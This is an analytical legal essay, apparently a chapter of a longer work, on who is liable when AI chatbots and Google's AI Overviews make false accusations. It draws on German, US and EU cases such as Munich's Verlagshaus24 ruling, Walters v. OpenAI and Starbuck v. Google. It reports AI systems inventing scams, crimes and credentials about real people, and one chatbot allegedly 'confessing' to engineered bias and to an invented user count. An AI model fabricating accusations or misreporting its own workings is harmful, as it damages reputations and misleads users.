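On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the German online shop Verlagshaus24 together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a summary that Google generates for the search, appeared above the links. It began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and included advice not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a similar overview in different words. Both overviews linked to a law firm's warning that didn't mention the shop or its owner.

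The publishing house that runs the shop emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February, together with a subsidiary that the first overview also named. Google replied that it couldn't deal with complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. Eight days later the search still produced much the same claims. Google asked for more information on 24 February. At some point the overviews began to include a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

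On 28 May, a regional court (*Landgericht*) in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). It treated Google as a direct interferer because the overviews were Google's own content and not just a display of search results. PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies three grounds in the court's reasoning.

One ground was the form of the overviews, which answered the search with a "yes", arranged the material under headings that the linked pages didn't use, and gave advice. The court held Google responsible for this because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. By itself, this ground would cover a great deal, since even a faithful summary of a false newspaper story is in its own words. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, objects that search engines have long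 organised information automatically, and doubts that putting the result into natural language should be enough to make it the provider's statement.

The court put more weight on what the overviews had invented. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies or said that they kept changing their names. Google therefore couldn't say that somebody else had made the claim, as it can when someone complains about an ordinary search result.

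The court's remaining ground was that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy. They couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those websites hadn't made. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, the publishers also couldn't have stopped a falsehood that takes some work to expose. As in Marsh's case, the lack of another speaker doesn't make the accusation Google's assertion. But the court had to decide who should stop the accusation, and it was relevant that only Google could.

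The court also explained why the earlier rulings didn't protect Google. People can find things on the internet without AI Overviews, and Google can compare an overview with the linked pages without contacting their authors. Autocomplete only suggests a question, while an overview gives an answer. The court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice.

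Google argued that nothing was left to ban because the overviews had changed. The court replied that Google hadn't given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and that nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again. Unlike a newspaper that has withdrawn an article, Google couldn't know whether its system would repeat the claims.

### Readers who stop at the headline

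At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. LG München I responded with a principle from German press law about the *Titelseitenleser*, a casual reader who looks only at the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement that is understandable on its own, the newspaper is liable for it even if the article inside corrects it. The court said the overviews also made complete statements, with no sign that they might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check them. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

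The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* had reasoned similarly about the link to the correct refund policy. The principle seems right for Marsh, because her reputation suffers when other people don't check, and they have little reason to check on her behalf.

A clear warning in the overview might have helped Google, since the court mentioned that there wasn't one, and at least one US court has given weight to such warnings. But readers can't use a general warning that AI makes mistakes to work out which claims are false. Someone who reads that Marsh took bribes, followed by "AI can make mistakes", may still decide not to vote for her.

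### Two claims that survived

The publishers failed to get two of the statements banned, one of which was that they worked with a certain debt collection company. The court had required Google to show that seriously damaging factual claims were true, and Google couldn't do so by pointing to customer reviews. But the court didn't think that working with debt collectors was damaging enough for this rule to apply. The publishers therefore had to show that the statement was false, and their sworn evidence didn't mention it.

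The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court said that this statement appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. It held that a court can ban a claim hidden between the lines only if it is a factual claim that readers would unavoidably infer. Otherwise speakers would have to foresee and reject every inference someone might make. Under this standard, Marsh would have difficulty stopping a chatbot from saying that builders get their permits easily and that she has bought a second house.

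But the court seems to have overlooked the last sentence of the first overview, which the judgment itself reproduces. That sentence warns of a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. Perhaps the judges thought this described the scheme and not the publishers, but it also tells readers to be extremely careful if they deal with the shop.

The judgment is a preliminary injunction, a quick, temporary order that protects the claimant. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on an appeal seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

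### Grok, two doctors and some perfumes

Other German courts had already dealt with similar cases under different laws. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law. It dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false, PPC Land reports.

Later that month, LG Hamburg (2025) made an order against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, Grok's account on the social network X had falsely stated that Campact, a German campaigning association, received government money. The court held that xAI operated the account and had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them there. It also thought users would give the statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. Grok's post is easier to compare with a newspaper article than Marsh's case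 is, because anyone on X could read it and it appeared under the name of the company's product.

The defence that no one intended the statement came up most directly in a case the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided on 12 May 2026. Two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run a cosmetic treatment company with a chatbot on its website. When asked about their qualifications, the chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". The doctors held none of these specialist titles, and the last two don't exist. A consumer association sued under the law on unfair competition. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers didn't come from any human decision. It added that an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about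 the doctors' qualifications.

The court accepted that no human had decided on the individual answers. It still regarded them as the company's conduct, because the company had decided to use the chatbot and could control how it communicated. The court saw evidence of this control in how easily the company had stopped the false answers after the complaint, using a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The judges compared the chatbot with a program that assembles contracts from stored passages. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had treated that program's output as its operator's conduct. People had written the passages in advance, but the judges thought this made no difference, since no human took part in answering a particular request.

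The evidence of control is weaker than the court suggests, because a company that can block a false claim after learning of it couldn't necessarily have blocked it before. The inference works for a clinic, which can easily foresee that patients will ask about its doctors' qualifications, but less well for a general-purpose assistant that could generate any accusation against anyone. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with the Canadian decision on Air Canada's chatbot. The Hamm ruling wasn't final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

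Vetrugno sees these German rulings as converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its system says. A Berlin judgment four days after Munich's doesn't fit that principle. A seller of branded perfumes had sued over AI answers that recommended cheaper imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google hadn't used the trademarks itself. The court thought a reasonably attentive user would recognise the answers as a new way of presenting search results and wouldn't expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google had no decisive influence on the answers' content, because it depended on what other people had published.

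The two cases raised different legal questions. Using a trademark means using it in one's own commercial communication, so Google could in principle be responsible for a statement without using the trademarks in it. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) also points out that the Berlin answers largely matched the search results, while the Munich overviews added claims of their own. These differences largely reconcile the judgments. But the Berlin court also said that users would understand the answers as summaries even if the AI didn't refer to its sources, which is hard to reconcile with the casual reader the Munich court had in mind.

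The Munich and Berlin judges also seem to disagree about control. The Munich judges looked at the algorithms, which only Google could change, while the Berlin judges looked at the particular answers, which nobody at Google had steered. A company can control a system's algorithms without steering its individual answers, so the law has to specify which kind of control matters.

### Section 230 and "another" provider

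In the United States, the answer may depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Congress passed it in response to a 1995 ruling by a New York court that the online service Prodigy was the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it removed offensive ones. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

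If a user posts on a forum that Marsh took bribes, the user is the information content provider and the forum is immune. Since a federal appeals court's ruling in 1997, courts have generally held that the forum stays immune even after a complaint, so a forum in the golf club proprietors' position could leave the post up. But the immunity covers only content from another provider, and a forum owner who helped write the accusation is a provider too.

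The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that the immunity doesn't cover generated text, because a company whose program composes a false accusation has created that information itself, at least in part. It doesn't help the company that the program learned its words from other people's texts, because every writer learns words from others. On this argument, the immunity could still protect a company whose chatbot accurately quotes a web page.

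Others, such as the lawyer Jess Miers, have argued that Section 230 should protect chatbots. They compare a chatbot to a search engine or autocomplete, which also predict what the user wants from material other people supplied. Courts often say that a service loses its immunity only if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. A developer could argue that it built a neutral tool, and that anything unlawful in a reply comes from the training texts and the user's question. Another argument, a practical one, is that developers without immunity would block true statements about real people to avoid lawsuits.

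A 2016 case partly supports their view. Colin O'Kroley searched for himself on Google and found a snippet that put his name directly after the words "indecency with a child". The words came from a page of Texas court cases, where the entry before his concerned that crime. He had nothing to do with the crime, and no person had chosen to put the two together. He sued for $19.2 trillion, but a federal appeals court held that Google was immune because cutting and displaying parts of someone else's page didn't make it the provider of the content.

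O'Kroley's case shows that Section 230 can apply even when an automatic process creates a false impression that nobody intended. But every word of the snippet was on the page, and a reader who clicked on the link would have seen the mistake. If no web page says that Marsh took bribes, it is hard to name another provider who supplied the accusation. The millions of people who wrote the training text supplied the language and perhaps some facts about her, but not the accusation. Volokh has the better argument in her case. The case of a chatbot that faithfully summarises a false article is harder, because another provider made the accusation but the chatbot generated the wording.

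### Meta's advertising tool

In March 2026 a federal court in California ruled on AI-generated text in a case about fraudulent advertisements. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram to persuade people to buy shares in a small Chinese company. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that one advertisement appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from television, promoting a share-tips group. The victims sued Meta, which owns both platforms, claiming that its Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the false text and images.

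Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage of *Bouck v. Meta*. Seeborg wrote that the tool wouldn't have come up with the text without the scammers' ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose claimants said only that Meta's algorithms had helped the advertisements to spread. Section 230 protected Meta there because the scammers alone had chosen the false content. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers a model's output only when it repeats existing material word for word.

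On that reading, Marsh would have a stronger case than the victims. The scammers had told Meta's tool what kind of promise they wanted to make, whereas a user who asks whether Marsh is honest hasn't supplied an accusation.

*Bouck* has limited authority, however. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge assumed the victims' allegations were true and made no findings about what the tool had done. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. In June, Seeborg dismissed the victims' case because, if Meta had helped make false statements that led people to buy shares, federal law on securities lawsuits barred their state-law claims. Another judge in the same court followed this reasoning in two similar cases in July. The argument that had defeated Meta's immunity therefore also defeated the victims' claims, though this wouldn't affect Marsh, whose complaint has nothing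 to do with shares.

### The user, the website and no one

The user who asked about Marsh is a less promising candidate for publisher than the developer, because the user is ordinarily the person who receives the accusation. Even a user who dictates the sentence that Marsh took bribes hasn't yet communicated it to another person. Users who post the reply online or send it to a neighbour become publishers, because repeating an accusation counts as publishing it again. Adding that a chatbot said it first usually doesn't protect them. Reposting doesn't remove the developer's responsibility for the original reply, although the developer has a good objection if the user dictated the accusation and was the only person to read it.

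A website is a publisher of an accusation if it contains that accusation. If a gossip site claimed that Marsh took bribes and the chatbot repeated it, Marsh might have a claim against both. But a site that only reported her election, or accused a different Helen Marsh, hasn't published the chatbot's accusation. In the Munich case, the law firm whose article appeared as a source had warned readers about someone else. The firm shouldn't be liable for a false connection that Google's system produced.

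The common law allows for the possibility that no one published the accusation. In an English case of 1915, a butler opened a letter addressed to someone else in the house and read it out of curiosity. The court held that the sender hadn't published the letter to him, because the sender had no reason to expect a butler to do that. A developer can't make this argument about its chatbot's users, because it offers them the chatbot so that they will read what it writes. It might have a better argument if the output of an internal test leaked, but not if it had connected the test to live websites.

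A publisher must have some connection with the communication, but needn't have wanted to communicate that particular message. In *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), a case before Australia's highest court, several media companies had posted news stories on their Facebook pages, where strangers commented about a young man called Dylan Voller. The companies said they hadn't intended to publish the comments. The court held that it was enough that they had voluntarily taken part in communicating them, by setting up the pages and inviting comments.

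German courts also disregard the speaker's intention when interpreting a statement. LG München I applied the constitutional court's rule that a statement's meaning is decided by how an unprejudiced and reasonable audience would understand it. This resembles the reasonable-reader theory of literary meaning, except that the judges didn't have to imagine an author. They could read the overview as an accusation, attribute it to Google and order Google to stop without finding that anyone there had thought about the bookshop.

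A claimant who wants damages, rather than just an order to stop, often has to show fault as well. If Marsh sued for damages in the United States, she would have to prove what the publisher knew or suspected about the accusation, because she is an elected official, but the company's staff may have known nothing about it.

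## Whose state of mind makes a publisher liable

Under the common law, a publisher could once be liable for libel regardless of what it knew or intended. In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, an English newspaper, printed a comic sketch about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham, on holiday in Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The writer and the editor said they had invented him. But there was a real Artemus Jones, a barrister who was neither a churchwarden nor from Peckham, and his friends testified that they had thought the sketch was about him. He accepted that nobody at the newspaper had been thinking of him. The jury still awarded him £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in *Hulton v Jones* (1910). Lord Loreburn said it was no defence that the person sued "intended in his own breast not to defame".

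The rule also applies to true statements. In *Newstead v London Express* (1940), a newspaper had correctly reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old Camberwell man, was a bigamist. Another Harold Newstead of about the same age lived in Camberwell, and the Court of Appeal held the newspaper liable to him, though the jury awarded him only a farthing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's true statement about a corrupt official abroad called Helen Marsh could defame the councillor if sensible residents thought it was about her.

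Parliament has since softened the rule. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher that had no reason to believe it was falsely defaming someone can offer a correction, an apology and compensation, and has a defence if the claimant refuses them. Nobody yet knows how English judges will treat a chatbot's mistakes. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025), no UK court had given judgment in an AI libel claim by November 2025.

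Strict liability is appealing in Marsh's case because she did nothing, while the company chose to offer the chatbot and earns money from it. The usual objection, which persuaded the US Supreme Court, is that publishers who must pay for every innocent mistake will print less, including less that is true.

### The American turn to fault

In 1960 *The New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. It contained several errors, such as the wrong title for a song that student protesters had sung. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 from a local jury, although the advertisement didn't name him. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official who sues over criticism of official conduct must prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher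 knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, this test doesn't depend on spite. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, and explained in 1968 that a reckless publisher is one that "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth. For private people who sue, the states have been free since 1974 to set their own standard, as long as they require some fault, and most have chosen negligence, which is easier to prove.

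Sullivan's lawyers pointed out that the newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted the advertisement. The Court replied that the presence of those articles didn't show that the *Times* knew the advertisement was false. The required state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people at the paper responsible for publishing it.

This rule helps AI companies a great deal. A model's training text may include the report that cleared Marsh, but having the report on file doesn't mean that anyone responsible at the company knew about it. The rule might protect the company even if the model internally marked the claim as false. Some models have internal patterns that track truth, and suppose one of these marked "Helen Marsh took bribes" as false while the model was generating it. No responsible person at the company would have known, so the company would lack actual malice. The answer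 would change if engineers had built an alarm to monitor that pattern and then ignored the alarm.

A company may also know how often its chatbot is wrong. Suppose a million answers about local officials contain 250 accusations of crime, 100 of them false. Only one answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation, but 40% of the accusations are false. A newspaper editor who knew that about a reporter's crime stories would have serious doubts about the next one. A manager who has seen the 40% figure is therefore in a weaker position than one who has seen only the rate for all answers. But that manager has doubts about accusations in general and has never seen the one about Marsh, and the Court's test concerns doubts about the statement at issue. A claimant would have to persuade a judge that doubts about the whole class are enough.

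### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American ruling to test these rules on a chatbot after the parties had gathered evidence was entirely in favour of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia's Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled against him on three grounds.

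One reason was that the reply defamed nobody. Under Georgia law, defamation depends on whether readers could reasonably understand a statement as describing "actual facts" about the claimant, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's general warnings. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also told him it couldn't open his link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. He also sat on the foundation's board. Within about an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false.

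Cason also found no fault. Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent man wouldn't "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others", as ABA Journal quotes him. Cason answered that publishers aren't negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would be strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. As a public figure, he also had to show actual malice, and he failed because OpenAI's expert had testified, without contradiction, that its efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading".

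Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no damage. He couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Cason was right that releasing a fallible product isn't negligence in itself. Negligence depends on which precautions were worth taking, and American judges often decide that with a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under the formula, someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Nobody gave Cason figures for this calculation, but suppose that for every million answers, a filter costs $30,000 and stops 90 false accusations that would each do $2,000 of damage on average. The filter prevents $180,000 of harm, so leaving it out is negligent.

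The comparison with the rest of the industry is less convincing. The law professor Eric Goldman points out on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard and so will nearly always meet it. But courts don't have to treat that standard as sufficient. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for the loss of barges they were towing in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

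### How much a warning excuses

OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour both as evidence of how a reader would understand the reply and as evidence that the company had taken care. How much weight such warnings deserve depends on the facts of the case.

Riehl had received specific warnings. A reader who learns that a chatbot can't open a document has good reason to distrust its summary of that document. A general notice that AI can make mistakes gives much less reason for distrust. A resident who takes it to mean that one statement in twenty is wrong should still be 95% confident that Marsh took bribes. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers defeat liability, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed.

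A warning is ambiguous evidence of the company's state of mind. It suggests that the company wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but it also proves that the company knew its product produced falsehoods. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories are untrue" under its title would still be reckless if it ran an accusation its editor seriously doubted.

Cason relied partly on the fact that Riehl wasn't fooled, which limits how far the ruling applies. The same reply might have been defamatory if it had been sent to a reader who had never used a chatbot. Other states don't require anyone to have believed the statement. In Delaware, for example, it is enough that a reader would have understood it as damaging, which helped the next claimant.

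### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity policies. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would give arguments for his execution when asked. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive among others. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, that month.

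Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced after that, between 14 August and 17 October. Some accuse him of rape, of stalking an ex-wife who doesn't exist, or of shooting a man in the leg, and four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, but didn't argue that any of the statements was true. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, denied the request on 24 July.

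A motion to dismiss comes before either side has to produce evidence. The judge, Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court, had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and ask whether he could conceivably win on them. Delaware's standard is lower than that of the federal courts, and a claim survives if it is possible, even if it isn't probable.

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who read the statements. Starbuck pointed to his children, his colleagues and two strangers who had approached him, and said Google's AI had told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. To show actual malice, he alleged that the AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that Starbuck was treating the system as unreliable except when it admitted wrongdoing, and that his own prompting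 had probably produced those admissions.

Adams declined to throw out the confessions. The judge reasoned that the AI might track whom it answers, and might have counted the users correctly and reported the number without manipulation by Starbuck. The AI might also have been able to examine its own design, found that someone built it to defame people like Starbuck, and accurately reported that bias. Adams called this theory sensational but wasn't willing to reject it before anyone had seen evidence.

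The ruling also leaves open who at Google would need to have known. Google said that a letter to its lawyers wasn't notice to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams replied that there is hardly any case law on how the "brought home" rule works for an AI system. He added that managing such a system is "certainly a team effort" and that the legal department might be among those responsible.

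The alleged bias makes this an unusual example of a statement nobody chose. If Starbuck is right, somebody chose the bias that produced the 22 sentences, even though nobody chose the sentences themselves. Deliberately biasing a model against a person and leaving the wording to chance would be no more innocent than telling a press officer to ruin his reputation and leaving the details to her.

### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

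An unreliable source can be right about its own unreliability, just as a man who lies constantly can truthfully admit it. The value of a system's confession as evidence depends on whether the system would have produced it even if it were false.

Chatbots tend to go along with what users suggest, so even an unbiased one may confess to bias when a user presses it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pressed chatbot confesses in 60% of conversations if its makers biased it and in 50% if they didn't. A confession then multiplies the odds of bias by 60/50, or 1.2, so odds of one to a thousand become 1.2 to a thousand. A confession is good evidence of bias only if unbiased chatbots rarely confess.

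The more basic problem with the count of users is that a model with fixed parameters does not keep track of its replies. Any record of who received which reply would be in Google's logs, and the model could use it only if someone had given it access to those logs. A language model can generate "2,843,917" as easily as "many", so the figure's precision is not evidence that anything was counted.

Research on models' descriptions of themselves gives the claim of bias slightly more support. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, using examples that never contained a word like "risky". When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. So a model can sometimes describe a tendency it acquired in training without having been told about it.

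A model's reports about its own internal workings are less dependable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the models tested are of roughly the same generation as the Gemini models in Starbuck's case.

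The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* quotes Gemini telling a user that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. That could be a genuine report of a disposition, or the model may have inferred it from a conversation full of its own corrected mistakes. Either way, the words "deliberate" and "engineered" go further, because they describe what Google's staff wanted. A tendency in the parameters would give the model no sign of whether an executive had ordered it or it had come from gossip in the training text.

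The confession also makes the question of who is speaking awkward for both sides. American courts can treat an employee's statement about her work as her employer's admission. If Gemini spoke for Google in the same way, its confession might count as Google's. But Google never appointed Gemini to describe its executives' motives, and a user can see that it didn't. If Gemini speaks for nobody, its output is more like an instrument reading, and Starbuck would have to show that the instrument measures what he says it does. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog founded by Eugene Volokh, calls the confessions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence at all.

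That seems right about a trial, but the harm is smaller at the pleading stage, because Google will then have to search its logs and its engineers' messages, which are better evidence on both claims than anything a chatbot says. The drawback is that anyone who can get a chatbot to confess might get a case that far. Adams could have reached the same result without the confessions, by relying on Starbuck's letters and the people who had read the statements.

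Surviving a motion to dismiss is also a modest victory. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports that Cason refused to dismiss Walters's case as well, but she later ruled against him on the evidence.

### A pardoned informant and a solar company

Jimmy Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon. Apple TV made a series about him. He says that in May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Each overview cited Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia page did not contain these claims. Keene complained to Google three times, and he says that each time it apologised and blamed its AI.

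On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let Keene sue over three of the four overviews. The fourth, which the case no longer covers, had said only that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Google relied on its warning that overviews may include mistakes. Keene's lawyers said their own test searches hadn't shown it, so Durkin disregarded the warning for the time being. He also distinguished Riehl, who had deliberately asked a chatbot for a piece of work and got repeated signs that it was unreliable, from someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google and wants a fact. He thought the link to Wikipedia made matters worse, because a citation suggests that somebody or something has checked the claim. The judges in Munich had reasoned similarly about links.

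Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint on 14 October. The complaint alleges that in June 2026, a year after the apologies, an overview still stated that he had a life sentence, and that others called him a "drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Google hadn't yet answered when the report appeared.

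Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have an easier case than Walters. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company says that Google's AI invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. It is seeking more than $100 million. Reason reports that Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a deadline, and the case went back to the Minnesota courts in January 2026. A local contractor is much less likely than a radio host to count as a public figure. If Wolf River is a private claimant, it needs to prove only that Google was careless. It can also point to readers who acted on what they read, which Walters couldn't.

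These cases are still few. In June 2026, Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counted the eighth and ninth in the United States. In both, the claimants say that AI summaries exaggerated what real documents alleged against them. Newspapers often face the same complaint, and a court can test it by comparing the summary with the document.

### After the letter arrives

Before anyone complains, a company may know that its chatbot will falsely accuse some councillor somewhere. From a letter in which Marsh proves her innocence, the company learns which councillor is accused, what the accusation is and which question prompts it. Suppose the chatbot accuses her in one of every 20 answers about her honesty, and 400 residents will ask before the election. About 20 of them should get the accusation, and the chance that none will is roughly one in a billion. A manager who reads the letter,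 believes it and does nothing knows that those 20 answers are false and has chosen to let them go out, even though nobody chose the sentences themselves.

A letter of complaint matters less in a case against a newspaper, because courts look at what a publisher knew when it published. The Supreme Court gave little weight to the *Times*'s later refusal to retract the advertisement about Montgomery. A chatbot writes each reply afresh, so a claimant can argue that every reply is a new publication, made after the company received the letter. The order of dates therefore matters in Starbuck's case, where both letters reached Google's lawyers before the first of the 22 statements. According to Volokh's blog, which dismisses the chatbot's confessions, continuing after such notice might be enough to show actual malice. Benesch, an American law firm, likewise tells claimants that a case over a single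 hallucination is hard, and that repeated falsehoods, notice and a failure to correct them make it stronger.

However, a letter has to be convincing. Guilty councillors also deny taking bribes, and American courts don't treat a bare denial as proof that a publisher knew better. Marsh should therefore enclose the inquiry's findings. Keene is in a good position because a company that apologises for an error can hardly say later that it believed the statement.

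The letter also has to cover the chatbot's later statements. Neither side gave Starbuck's letters to the court, so their exact contents are unknown. If he complained only about a false link to a white supremacist, Google would have learned that its system was unreliable about Starbuck, but not that he had never shot anyone. Google's apologies to Keene over a life sentence don't obviously show that it knew "kingpin" was false. A sensible rule would treat notice of one fabrication as a reason to check other serious accusations against the same person. But this is closer to a duty of care than to a test of knowledge, and public figures have to prove more than carelessness.

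The hardest case is a company that tries to fix the problem and only partly succeeds. Suppose it installs a filter that stops nine out of ten accusations against Marsh. On average, two of the 400 residents would still receive one, and there is an 87% chance that at least one would. Under a literal reading of the Supreme Court's test, the company would be publishing with knowledge of falsity, since its staff know that the accusation is untrue and will probably appear again. Goldman reads Cason's decision as implying that steps against hallucination rule out actual malice altogether. Neither reading is attractive, because the first gives a company no protection for honest efforts and the second would protect it even if it made only a token effort. A court could ask what else the company might have done, such as blocking answers about Marsh and bribery until it had a better fix.

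### Rules that don't look for a mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention, people can escape it by handing a task to a program that has none. They propose that courts instead judge AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and apply those standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use those systems. The law already sometimes presumes that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, and it sometimes imposes strict liability.

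Ayres and Balkin take defamation as an example. The actual malice rule exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs. A program can't be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its output the same protection. They compare a chatbot that defames someone to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist.

Although a program can't fear liability, its developers can, and they might make their chatbots refuse to discuss councillors at all. Ayres and Balkin can answer that a duty of reasonable care requires only precautions whose benefits justify their burdens, and that silence has drawbacks too. The strength of the objection depends on how much protection the output deserves as speech. Their proposal does remove an oddity of the present rule, under which a company is safer from liability the less its staff find out about what its chatbot says.

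Product liability doesn't require even carelessness. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault.

The directive won't help Marsh, however. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Reputation isn't on the list, and the preamble says that purely economic losses aren't enough by themselves. If the accusation made her clinically depressed, that would be the right kind of harm, but the preamble also says that information is not a product.

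A case under the previous directive shows what that exclusion can mean. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic reaction and sued. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice might be treated differently, because the product itself generates the advice, whereas paper only carries it. No court has yet decided that question under the new directive.

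California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, which since 1 January 2026 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The German cosmetic clinic that blamed the invented specialist titles on its chatbot's independence couldn't have raised that defence in California. Techdirt reports that federal appeal judges reasoned similarly about hacking in August 2026, ruling that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer, though it can be hard to work out which person.

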